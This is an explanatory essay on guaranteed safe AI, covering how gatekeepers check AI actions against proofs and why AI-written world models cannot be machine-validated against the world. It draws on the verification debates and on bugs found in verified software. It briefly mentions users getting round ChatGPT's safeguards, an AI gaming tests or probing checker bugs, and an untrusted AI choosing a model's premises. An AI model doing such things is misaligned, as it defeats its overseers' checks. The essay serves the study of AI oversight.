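# Why AI-generated world models cannot be checked the way proofs can

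## What does a safety proof about an AI system prove?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or machine meets a written requirement. Testing shows only how a system behaved on the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every input that the requirement mentions. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the firms that apply formal verification to hardware or software.

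Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals to bring this kind of proof to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family; the paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper argues that testers can find dangerous behaviour in an AI system before its release, but that a failure to find any is weak evidence that none exists. For example, evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

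### The gatekeeper

The proposals combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether an action, or a policy (a rule for choosing actions), meets the specification according to the world model.

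*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls the assembled safeguard a "gatekeeper". In a simple version, an AI system proposes an action and submits a proof certificate, a record of a proof that the action stays within the specification. A small trusted program checks the certificate step by step, and the action goes ahead if every step holds. If a step fails or no certificate arrives, the gatekeeper blocks the action and hands control to a backup policy, which performs less well but has a guarantee that holds in more situations.

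The certificate lets people rely on a proof without trusting whoever found it, which matters a good deal when the finder is an AI. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues say a sufficient checker takes a few hundred lines of code, few enough for a person to read them all. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that such a checker will be much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because the system has to prove its code correct in all cases.

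In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the thesis, Ammann reports that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann also reports that ARIA has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools for modelling and proof, focusing first on cybersecurity. The logic of the guarantee is the same in both versions.

The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues shows this logic most clearly. A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. Using a set instead of a single distribution lets the modeller leave some matters open without assigning them probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The specification ψ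 gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value from the policy and the model alone, without the world itself as an input. A system qualifies if V(π, m) falls within a permissible set.

The result is therefore a conditional. With M for the model, P for the policy and S for the specification, it reads:

*If the world behaves as M describes, then P satisfies S.*

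A verifier may also return a weaker result than "yes", such as an upper limit on the probability of harm under M.

This is true of formal verification in general, not only of AI. In the usual procedure, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe it in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. The verifier returns yes or no, with a counterexample for a no and sometimes a certificate for a yes. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) likewise defines formal verification as a check on "a particular formal description" of the system. Wing observes that whoever runs the check must assume that the descriptions of the environment and the property are correct.

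For ordinary software, that assumption is usually reasonable. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that a conventional program is correct relative to a fixed and known model of the machine that runs it, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designer knows only partly at best. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables a model would need, let alone all the ways they might behave.

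### A braking rule, on asphalt and on ice

Suppose an AI drives a vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) along a straight road. According to the world model M, the vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which its speed doesn't change. It then slows at a constant rate, which M specifies only as between 4 and 8 m/s². The specification S is that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle. The policy P is to keep at least 60 metres of clear road ahead, and to brake fully before the clear distance drops below that.

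At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

The vehicle travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the reaction time. The second term grows as braking weakens, so the worst case under M is a = 4, which gives 400/(2 × 4) = 50 metres of braking and 60 metres in all. At a = 8, the total is only 35 metres. The vehicle cannot travel further than 60 metres under M, which completes the proof that P satisfies S.

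A gatekeeper could use it to check an AI that chooses an action once a second. If the AI proposes to hold its speed with 85 metres clear ahead, 65 metres would remain one second later. That is enough, so the gatekeeper allows the action. With 75 metres clear, holding speed would leave only 55, so the gatekeeper blocks the action and applies the brakes.

Now put ice on the road, so that the vehicle can brake at only 2 m/s². It needs 10 + 400/(2 × 2) = 110 metres. If it has 60, it is still moving at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h, when it reaches the obstacle. Every line of the proof remains correct, because the proof was about braking rates from 4 to 8 and the road has supplied a rate of 2. The checker made no mistake either. Even the gatekeeper's own emergency braking fails, since the same range of rates stood behind the decision that 60 metres was enough for it. (An engineer could widen the range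 in M until it took in ice, and would pay for that with a much longer gap on every dry road.)

The example is a simplified version of a rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. In 2019, Intel and Mobileye were running RSS in their test fleet of automated cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets aside absolute safety because a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing to ensure that none of its neighbours will drive into it. It aims instead for safety under reasonable assumptions about how badly other road users might behave. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the rules, explains that these assumptions reduce a question about the future to a condition on present speeds and distances that the car can check at once, and that without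 some such assumptions nobody could ensure future safety.

For one car following another, the RSS minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2 a_min) − v_f²/(2 a_max),

or zero if the sum is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a_acc is the hardest it might accelerate during that time, a_min is the weakest braking it can count on, and a_max is the hardest braking the front car can manage. Set v_f and a_acc to zero and the formula for the lone vehicle comes back.

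*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) computes the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or better (g being the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the front car still has good grip, the gap is 695.3 metres. The difference comes entirely from the rear car's braking ability, which the equation takes as given. The paper lists events that could make such braking assumptions false, including a road that suddenly ices over, a boulder that stops the front car faster than any brake could, and a spilled cargo of slime eels.

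### Three gaps

The crash on ice happens because the model doesn't match the world. A sound proof can also leave people unsafe in two other ways, and each problem needs a different remedy.

One is a gap between the specification and the intention behind it. The RSS equation itself had a small one. It compares where the two cars stop, and Koopman and colleagues noticed that a rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while braking, even though its calculated stopping point was behind it. The original algebra was correct about the stopping points but didn't check whether the cars touched on the way. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases. Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, remarks that deciding when verification is finished often depends on whether engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones. Specifying the right properties gets harder as the task becomes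 more open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues take the case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and concede that "harm" has vague boundaries and that any easily measured proxy may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

The other gap is between the mathematical description of a device and the actual device. The proof about P covers P only as written. If a technician installs a version of the software with 50 in place of 60, the proof does not cover that version. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and they suggest extending the proofs to chips and sensors that reveal tampering. Ammann raises the related problem that someone who receives a certificate from another organisation needs good reason to think it applies to the system in question.

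The engineer chooses where to draw the line between the device and the world. In the example, the braking rate is part of M, so worn brake pads count as a mismatch between model and world, as ice does, rather than as a fault in the device.

That gap has always existed. In 2012, when people mostly wrote environment models by hand, Seshia noted that verification can miss bugs because the environment model is wrong. Now AI may write the models too. Dalrymple proposed that frontier AI systems should help to build the world models, and that teams of human experts should audit the result because it would serve as the "root of trust" for everything certified against it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people still have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and the assumptions around them. A proof checker protects its users from a careless or dishonest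 prover, but not from a careless or dishonest modeller, because the model is among the premises. If an AI had written "between 4 and 8" for a road in January, the certificate would still have passed.

### Verification, validation and adequacy

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means proving that something satisfies a formal statement, for example that 60 metres is enough if braking never falls below 4 m/s². Validation means gathering evidence that a model fits the world well enough for a stated use, for example by driving the vehicle on wet, worn and frozen surfaces and measuring how fast it slows.

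People who build simulations have long distinguished verification from validation. The US Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001) treats them as distinct but related processes, and ties a simulation's credibility to its fitness for the intended use and its performance relative to the real objects it represents. NASA grades the evidence on a scale, whereas a proof is either valid or not. According to the summary of NASA's 2024 modelling standard in Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the levels run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, which for validation means that all of a model's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system.

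Validation aims to establish adequacy, a model's fitness for a stated purpose. An adequate model can leave out almost everything. M omits the colour of the vehicle and the name of the road, and it may still be perfectly good for stopping safely on dry asphalt. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. Adequacy also differs from precision. Suppose that dry-road braking averages 6 m/s², and that a second model gives the rate as exactly 6. The second model would predict the typical stop better than M does, but a proof based on it would certify a gap of about 43 metres, which a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² would overrun by about 17 metres.

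### Why the proposal needs a world model

Some properties of an AI system can be proved without a model of its surroundings. An engineer can prove that a controller orders full braking whenever its distance sensor reads less than 60 metres, or that a small change to a camera image never changes the label an image classifier gives it. These properties relate a system's inputs to its outputs, so the proof needs to describe only the software. Whether the vehicle stops in time also depends on the tyres and the road, so a proof that it will stop needs a description of them too. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish input-output relations from input-outcome relations, and harm to people is an outcome. In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple writes that specifications that mention only inputs and outputs are enough for some useful properties but not for "any physical kind of safety".

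Proponents also argue that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it makes the beliefs easier to challenge. Somebody who reads that a car brakes at "between 4 and 8 m/s²" can object that roads freeze, but nobody can make that objection to an assumption hidden in a neural network's training data. However, writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, and being able to object helps only if somebody with the relevant knowledge reads the assumption and does so.

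The definition of guaranteed safe AI does require the model to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate these effects, meaning that it should allow at least everything that can really happen and perhaps more. The definition also requires the verifier to supply a quantitative guarantee with respect to the model, and when that guarantee is a proof, a few hundred lines of code can check it. That check does not establish that the model covers everything it should. For the braking rule, somebody would have to know that the vehicle will never be on a surface where it brakes at less than 4 m/s². That depends on roads, tyres and weather, which the proof does not examine.

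## Why can a machine check a proof but not whether a model fits the world?

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying one of a fixed set of rules to earlier lines. A checker confirms this for each line in turn. In the proof about the braking rule, one line is "the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² or more". The checker finds it among the premises and allows later lines to use it. The verdict depends only on the text, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof, what they wanted, or whether they understood it.

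In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean over 11 days. A companion report, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026), says that people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

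Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines, because Lean and two independent checkers have checked them, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The agents wrote some false statements along the way, and other agents caught several of these early. That saved work, but the result would have been sound without it, because a false statement has no proof for the checker to accept unless the axioms are contradictory. Someone who wants to rely on the theorem has to understand the one line that people wrote. A comparison program has confirmed that this line matches the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

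### The same model in July and in January

Suppose a program reads a world model and reports whether it is adequate for a given specification, and its input is the braking model M, with its range of 4 to 8 m/s². M is adequate in July, when the vehicle will meet no surface on which it brakes at less than 4 m/s², but inadequate in January, when the roads freeze. The text of M is the same in both months, so the program receives the same input and must return the same answer, which is wrong in one of those months.

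Engineers give the program more data, such as a weather report, a thermometer reading and a log of recent stops. This helps a great deal, but the data are still only evidence about the road. Two stretches of road can match on every reading and differ around the next bend, so the program would give the same answer for both even if the model fits only one. A proof checker doesn't have this problem because whether a line follows from the lines above it depends only on the proof and the rules of logic.

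A machine can still check many things about a model and catch real mistakes. But each check below would pass a model that sends a vehicle on ice into an obstacle.

| Check | What a pass establishes | How a bad winter model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and units | The model is a well-formed program and adds metres only to metres | "Between 4 and 8 m/s²" is well formed |
| Consistency | The model does not contradict itself | A world without ice involves no contradiction |
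| Probabilities sum to one | The model shares out all its probability among the outcomes it lists | It gives 0.9 to dry roads and 0.1 to wet ones, and does not list ice |
| Refinement | The model allows everything that a second, more detailed model can do | The detailed model covers only tyres on bare asphalt |
| Agreement with recorded data | The model's predictions match the stops in the log | The log runs from May to September |

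The first three checks involve only the model. A refinement check compares it with another model, but leaves open whether that second model fits the world. Only the comparison with data tests the model against the world, and it covers only the stops that somebody recorded.

### A moonrise over Greenland

This argument is much older than guaranteed safe AI. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody launched a counter-attack. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen.

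Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that there was no reason to think a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm. The designers would have written both the program and its specification in terms of the same model, which left out lunar echoes. Verification examines the link between the computer and the model, but Smith found no theory of the link between the model and the world, and little agreement on what one would look like. Because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree with each other, Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

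In Smith's account, mathematics is the exception because its subject matter already consists of models and abstract structures. This is why Fermat's theorem suits machine checking so well. It is about whole numbers, which Mathlib defines, so nobody has to observe the world to check that they behave as described.

Smith objected that running a program in a simulator does not test the second link, because engineers build simulators out of models too. A simulated run tests the program against a model rather than the world. The example at the time was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield. It was expected to need ten million lines of code, and nobody could test it in the real conditions of a nuclear war. The same objection applies to an AI-written world model that agrees with a physics engine. The agreement is useful, but somebody still has to find out whether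 the physics engine is right about the question at hand.

Parts of Smith's paper are out of date. In 1985, verifiers could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, and Smith counted size among the obstacles. AI systems that write millions of lines of checked proof have since removed much of that obstacle. They haven't improved the link between model and world, and better proof search won't either, because it works only on the link between program and model.

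### Fetzer's impossibility claim

Three years after Smith, the philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which act as causes inside physical machines. People can prove things about an algorithm by deduction, but they can learn how a machine behaves only from experience. Fetzer therefore concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

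In *Editorial Process Verification*, a reply sent to the magazine, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) called the article irresponsible and dangerous. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers in the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised just that. Hoare had written that people could in principle use deduction alone to work out, from a program's text, all the consequences of executing it.

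The logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence in a column on the dispute. Hoare had referred to the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to say that the quotation left out those four words. Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the proof is impossible. A proof is possible if it means the mathematical description, but how useful the proof is depends on how accurate the description is.

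In his column *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) had called the underlying mistake the "Fallacy of Identification", which is confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Mathematicians do this all the time, and it does no harm as long as they remember at the end of the proof that the two are different. But Barwise thought Fetzer's conclusion was far too gloomy, because program verification is applied mathematics. If a gap between model and object made it worthless, predicting the orbits of planets would be worthless too.

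Barwise also thought that the gap was unusually small for computers and much larger for their surroundings. He noted that many of the "bugs" in released programs are really situations that the designers failed to anticipate, and that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a program's users. The gap is smaller for computers because a chip maker designs each chip to behave like its model and throws away the ones that don't, whereas roads can't be thrown away for failing to match M.

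The two camps have since moved closer together. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends verification and holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein what is left to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs. The list includes code that the proofs assume is correct, the kernel's timing, and whether its interface is what people intended. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later stated Smith's 1985 conclusion almost word for word. She wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes.

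### Why agreement with data falls short

No proof can connect a model to the world, and Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that measurements could not verify or validate earth scientists' models either. The question had practical importance because governments wanted groundwater models to show that proposed nuclear-waste sites would stay safe, and officials had begun to describe such models as "verified" or "validated".

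Their main reason is that a model's predictions can match the data even if the model is wrong. A correct model's predictions will match the data, but inferring from a match that the model is correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. More than one model can produce the same output, and two errors inside a model can cancel out, often without any sign.

This can easily happen with the braking formula. Suppose a test vehicle travelling at 20 m/s always stops in 43.3 metres. One engineer explains this by a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 6 m/s², which gives 10 + 33.3 metres. Another assumes a reaction time of 1 second and a rate of about 8.6 m/s², which gives 20 + 23.3 metres. Both models fit every stop in the log, but at 30 m/s the first predicts 90 metres and the second 82.5. If the first engineer is right, a gatekeeper that relies on the second model will allow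 7.5 metres too little for the vehicle to stop.

Modellers usually guard against this by holding back some data for a later test, and in this example a few stops at 30 m/s would expose the mistake. But Oreskes and colleagues observed that when groundwater modellers did this, the model typically fitted the held-back data poorly, and the modellers then adjusted it until it fitted that data too, so the data no longer provided an independent test. Oreskes and colleagues added that even a model that passes without such adjustment has been checked only against the past, because a small error in the inputs may not show over a few decades of records and may still grow large over the much longer period for which the waste stays dangerous.

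World models written as programs have a further weakness. Paulson points out that an experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car would cope with a steep hill or a dirt road. Software offers no such assurance. The equivalent would be a car that drove well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A measured friction curve usually changes gradually between measurements, but one misplaced condition in a program can make a model accurate at every tested point and absurd at the next.

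Oreskes and colleagues accept that their argument, read strictly, applies to every empirical statement, including those that bridge builders rely on. In place of verification they offer "confirmation", which comes in degrees and grows stronger with the number and variety of observations. This is close to what engineers mean by validation, so part of the disagreement is about a word. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. Confirming observations make a model more credible but never prove it correct, so somebody has to decide how much confirmation is enough.

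### Deriving the model from physics

The most ambitious way to avoid the problem is to deduce models from the laws of nature instead of fitting them to data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe world models that come with a proof that they are sound abstractions of basic physics. Physics is unfinished, but they argue that its best current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity are irrelevant to present-day AI systems. The specification would then require the system to stay within the domains where the theories hold. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to need an immense amount of computation.

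Even if somebody derives a world model from the laws of physics, the model still depends on two empirical premises, the laws themselves and the state of the world at the start. The laws are easily the safer premise. On a level road, tyres with a friction coefficient μ can slow a vehicle at no more than μg, where g is 9.8 m/s². The limit is about 6.9 m/s² when μ is 0.7 and about 2 m/s² when μ is 0.2. The formula comes from physics, and in principle μ could also be calculated from the positions of all the molecules in the tyre and the road surface. But nobody can derive from the laws alone that water froze on a particular bridge last night. The derivation has replaced the premise "the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² or more" with the premise "there is no ice ahead", and a proof checker can't confirm either.

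Nobody can calculate a road molecule by molecule, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building models in layers, citing how scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. The fluid layer is a good example of what can go wrong between layers. The Euler equations describe a fluid as a continuous substance with no molecules and no viscosity, the internal friction that molecules cause. In 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof that the equations in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite values in a finite time, under a smooth outside force.

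No real fluid reaches infinite values. At very small scales viscosity becomes important, as a researcher explains in Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, and at even smaller scales the fluid is no longer continuous. Oreskes and colleagues made the general point in 1994 that a model that averages over small distances loses whatever happens below them. So the theorem is correctly proved for the equations, but its conclusion is false for water.

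The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity but still leave out the molecules. *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* (Peltz), a Caltech news item about an earlier Euler proof, says that a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations too would mean something was wrong with them. *Navier-Stokes in the news* (Cook, 2026) says that such theoretical properties are of little practical interest. Both can be right, since engineers will go on using the equations for pipes and aircraft wings, where decades of measurement support them. A theorem about the equations doesn't establish where that support ends.

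Protein design has the opposite difficulty. The laws governing how atoms attract one another are well established, but no one can use them to calculate how two large molecules will interact accurately enough to skip the experiment. Suppose an AI designs a hundred proteins to bind to a target, and eleven do so in the laboratory. That may be a very good rate for finding drugs, because researchers can keep the eleven and discard the rest. A gatekeeper can't discard its mistakes this way if a single wrong approval would be a disaster.

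Physics cannot be used to prove that a device matches its description either. Someone who uses an AI service over the internet could check every line of a flawless certificate and still not know whether it describes the system they are connected to. Similarly, the owner of a DNA synthesiser could not know from a certificate alone whether the machine's circuit boards match their description. An inspector can help, but an inspection provides evidence about a physical object, not a proof.

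### Proof checkers rest on assumptions too

A defender of guaranteed safe AI might reply that models and proofs differ less sharply than they seem to. A proof checker runs on a physical computer, which can fail, and its code may contain a bug. The axioms might be contradictory, and no system as strong as those mathematicians use can prove its own consistency. Barwise adds that a formal proof is itself a mathematical model of how mathematicians prove things, and that many published versions of the rules of logic contained mistakes.

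All of this is correct, so trust in a checked proof is ultimately empirical. But a checker relies on the same assumptions for every proof, so each proof run through it adds to the evidence for them. People can also test them by repetition. If a stray fault made one computer accept a bad line, a second computer would almost certainly reject it, and a separately written checker, like those that rechecked the Fermat proof, guards against a bug in the first. Each world model, however, depends on new assumptions, and running M on a second computer or through a second checker would reproduce "between 4 and 8" without testing them.

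An untrusted AI also has more influence when it writes a world model than when it writes a proof, because it chooses the model's premises. An AI that writes a proof could look for a bug in the checker, which is a good reason to keep checkers small, but it doesn't choose the axioms or the hardware.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests software on randomly generated inputs, and does not object to formal verification itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds described the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues and objected that it hadn't solved the problem, "you've just moved it around a bit". The framework's users still have to convince everyone else that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing their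 worries and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One of their several answers was that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification under the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For a gatekeeper that decides once a second, an hour is 3,600 steps. With ε at one in a million, the vehicle gets through the hour safely with a probability of at least 99.6%. With ε at one in ten thousand, that lower bound falls to about 70%. A checker could confirm this arithmetic, but the guarantee also depends on the value of ε, which is a claim about the world that somebody has to support with evidence.

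They also argue that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world can be modelled accurately. That may well be true, but it shows only that a good enough model could exist. People would still need a way to recognise it among the others. Moreover, the AI needs to be accurate only about what affects the success of its plans, whereas a safety model must also be right about their side effects.

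Their broadest reply is that the objection applies to every safety strategy, since all of them rest on assumptions and theirs at least states them. This succeeds as a defence against Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, because a threat modeller who decides that some danger is remote also relies on a picture of the world, usually one that nobody has written down. Replacing one question with another can also be progress. Nobody knows how to tell by inspection whether a neural network will ever drive into something, but a test driver can start checking whether the vehicle can always brake at 4 m/s². The proof then guarantees that the reasoning from the braking answer to the collision answer contains no mistake.

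This reply also weakens the criticism that Dalrymple and colleagues make of purely empirical testing, which is that it depends on strong assumptions, above all that the test conditions resemble those of use. Validating a world model depends on the same assumption. If every strategy rests on beliefs about the world, then a guarantee relative to a model is only as strong as the evidence for that model, and it has to be compared with the alternatives case by case to see which needs fewer and more easily tested assumptions. The guarantee would probably be the better choice for a vehicle on a closed track, but this is much less clear for a system that advises millions of people, since a model of how they will act on the advice might need more untested assumptions than a trial with some of them.

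A model also makes explicit only the assumptions its author thought to include. The designers of the warning system at Thule had not considered that the moon reflects radar, so a reviewer of their model would have found no false statement about it to correct.

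## What has gone wrong in verified systems whose assumptions were false?

For decades, computer scientists have proved properties of working software, and others have then tried to break it. The results show how often false assumptions cause trouble. They come from the setting best suited to verification because, as Barwise observed, the gap between a model and the real thing is unusually small for computers.

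The trusted computing base of a software proof is everything the proof assumes is correct. This usually includes the specification, the verification tools, the operating system, the hardware, and any unverified code that connects the verified program to the rest of the machine. A bug in any of these can make a verified system fail.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, so that it can keep working when one of them fails. Such systems are hard to get right because a message can arrive late, twice or never. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three that had machine-checked proofs. The developers of IronFleet and Verdi set out to prove that a group of servers answers its clients just as a single server would. Chapar's developers set out to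 prove that no client sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the message it answers.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and ran it while another program duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. They found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the operating system and the network, two were in specifications, and three were in verification tools. Some of the shim-layer bugs came from these assumptions:

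| What the developers assumed | What can happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The network delivers each message exactly once (Chapar) | It drops or duplicates a packet | Clients read old values, or see a reply without the original message |
| One read operation returns a client's whole request (Verdi) | It returns part of the request | The server crashes |
| If a saved snapshot won't open, there isn't one (Verdi) | The operating system reports a temporary error | The server behaves as if earlier operations had never happened |
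| Packets can be any size (Verdi) | A server that is about 2,500 requests behind needs a packet over the limit | The leading server stops answering clients |
| Stack memory won't run out (Verdi) | A server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | The leading server crashes |

The last crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it uses. IronFleet's developers, by contrast, had proved that every message fits into a network packet. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and no shim-layer bugs were found in it.

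IronFleet's specification had a gap. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and it still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't count this protection as part of the property they were proving. Customers would probably still care about it, because without it a payment could go through twice.

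The bugs in the tools were stranger. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. A build tool read only the first message in the output, which listed no errors, and missed the later one reporting the crash. It therefore approved every program without warning, even programs that asserted a falsehood. The fault lay outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. A gatekeeper could fail in the same way if the software around a correct checker treated a crash as a pass.

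The team also looked for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none in more than eight months. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base. But lack of effort is unlikely to explain why they found no protocol bugs, since they expected to find some.

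Most of the bugs occurred in interface code that typically ran to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the assumptions alone, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Verification therefore has a practical benefit that its critics tend to overlook. Once the proofs have covered the complicated part, people know which small part to test.

### A verified compiler

A compiler translates a program that people write into machine instructions. CompCert is a compiler for the C language, and its developers proved that much of its translation preserves what the program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs that each have a single correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results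 differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end, which reads the C program. One of these bugs made a compiled program compute that −1 is not less than or equal to 1.

Two more involved the formal description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field that cannot hold a number below −32,768. The description left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The theorem was true of a processor with a wider field. The developers had expected the assembler, which runs next, to reject any number that didn't fit, and it rejected this one.

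Csmith mainly targets the middle of a compiler, which rearranges programs to make them run faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. They tested the version of CompCert then under development for about six CPU-years and found no wrong code at all. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't cover those features. Within that limit, the result is remarkable because the same method easily found faults in well-tested commercial products.

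CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to part of the front end, but nobody can extend them to everything. Regehr, of the Csmith team, later wrote that trusting CompCert means either checking that its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right or using another method, such as comparing it with other compilers.

### The seL4 kernel and its hardware

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. The seL4 kernel's developers have proved that the binary code of its ARM and RISC-V versions does what its specification describes "and nothing more". They have also proved that no program can change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without permission. The proofs also rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common kinds of programming error, though not every property holds on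 every platform.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. The hardware has to work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of ARM assembly code have to be correct, and so do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof further assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, and the developers state that they know this to be false. The model leaves out timing, for example, so a program might infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

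Rowhammer broke the first of these assumptions on many machines. In 2014, researchers reported that a program could flip bits in a row of memory cells by rapidly and repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google used the effect to let an ordinary program take control of a Linux system. On vulnerable memory, the same technique could in principle change data that seL4's integrity theorem protects, even if the kernel executed every instruction correctly.

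The seL4 developers had already warned that a cosmic ray might change memory at random and that their proof would then no longer apply. An engineer who estimated the probability of such random errors would get a tiny number, but that estimate would be useless for judging the risk from someone who causes errors deliberately and can target them.

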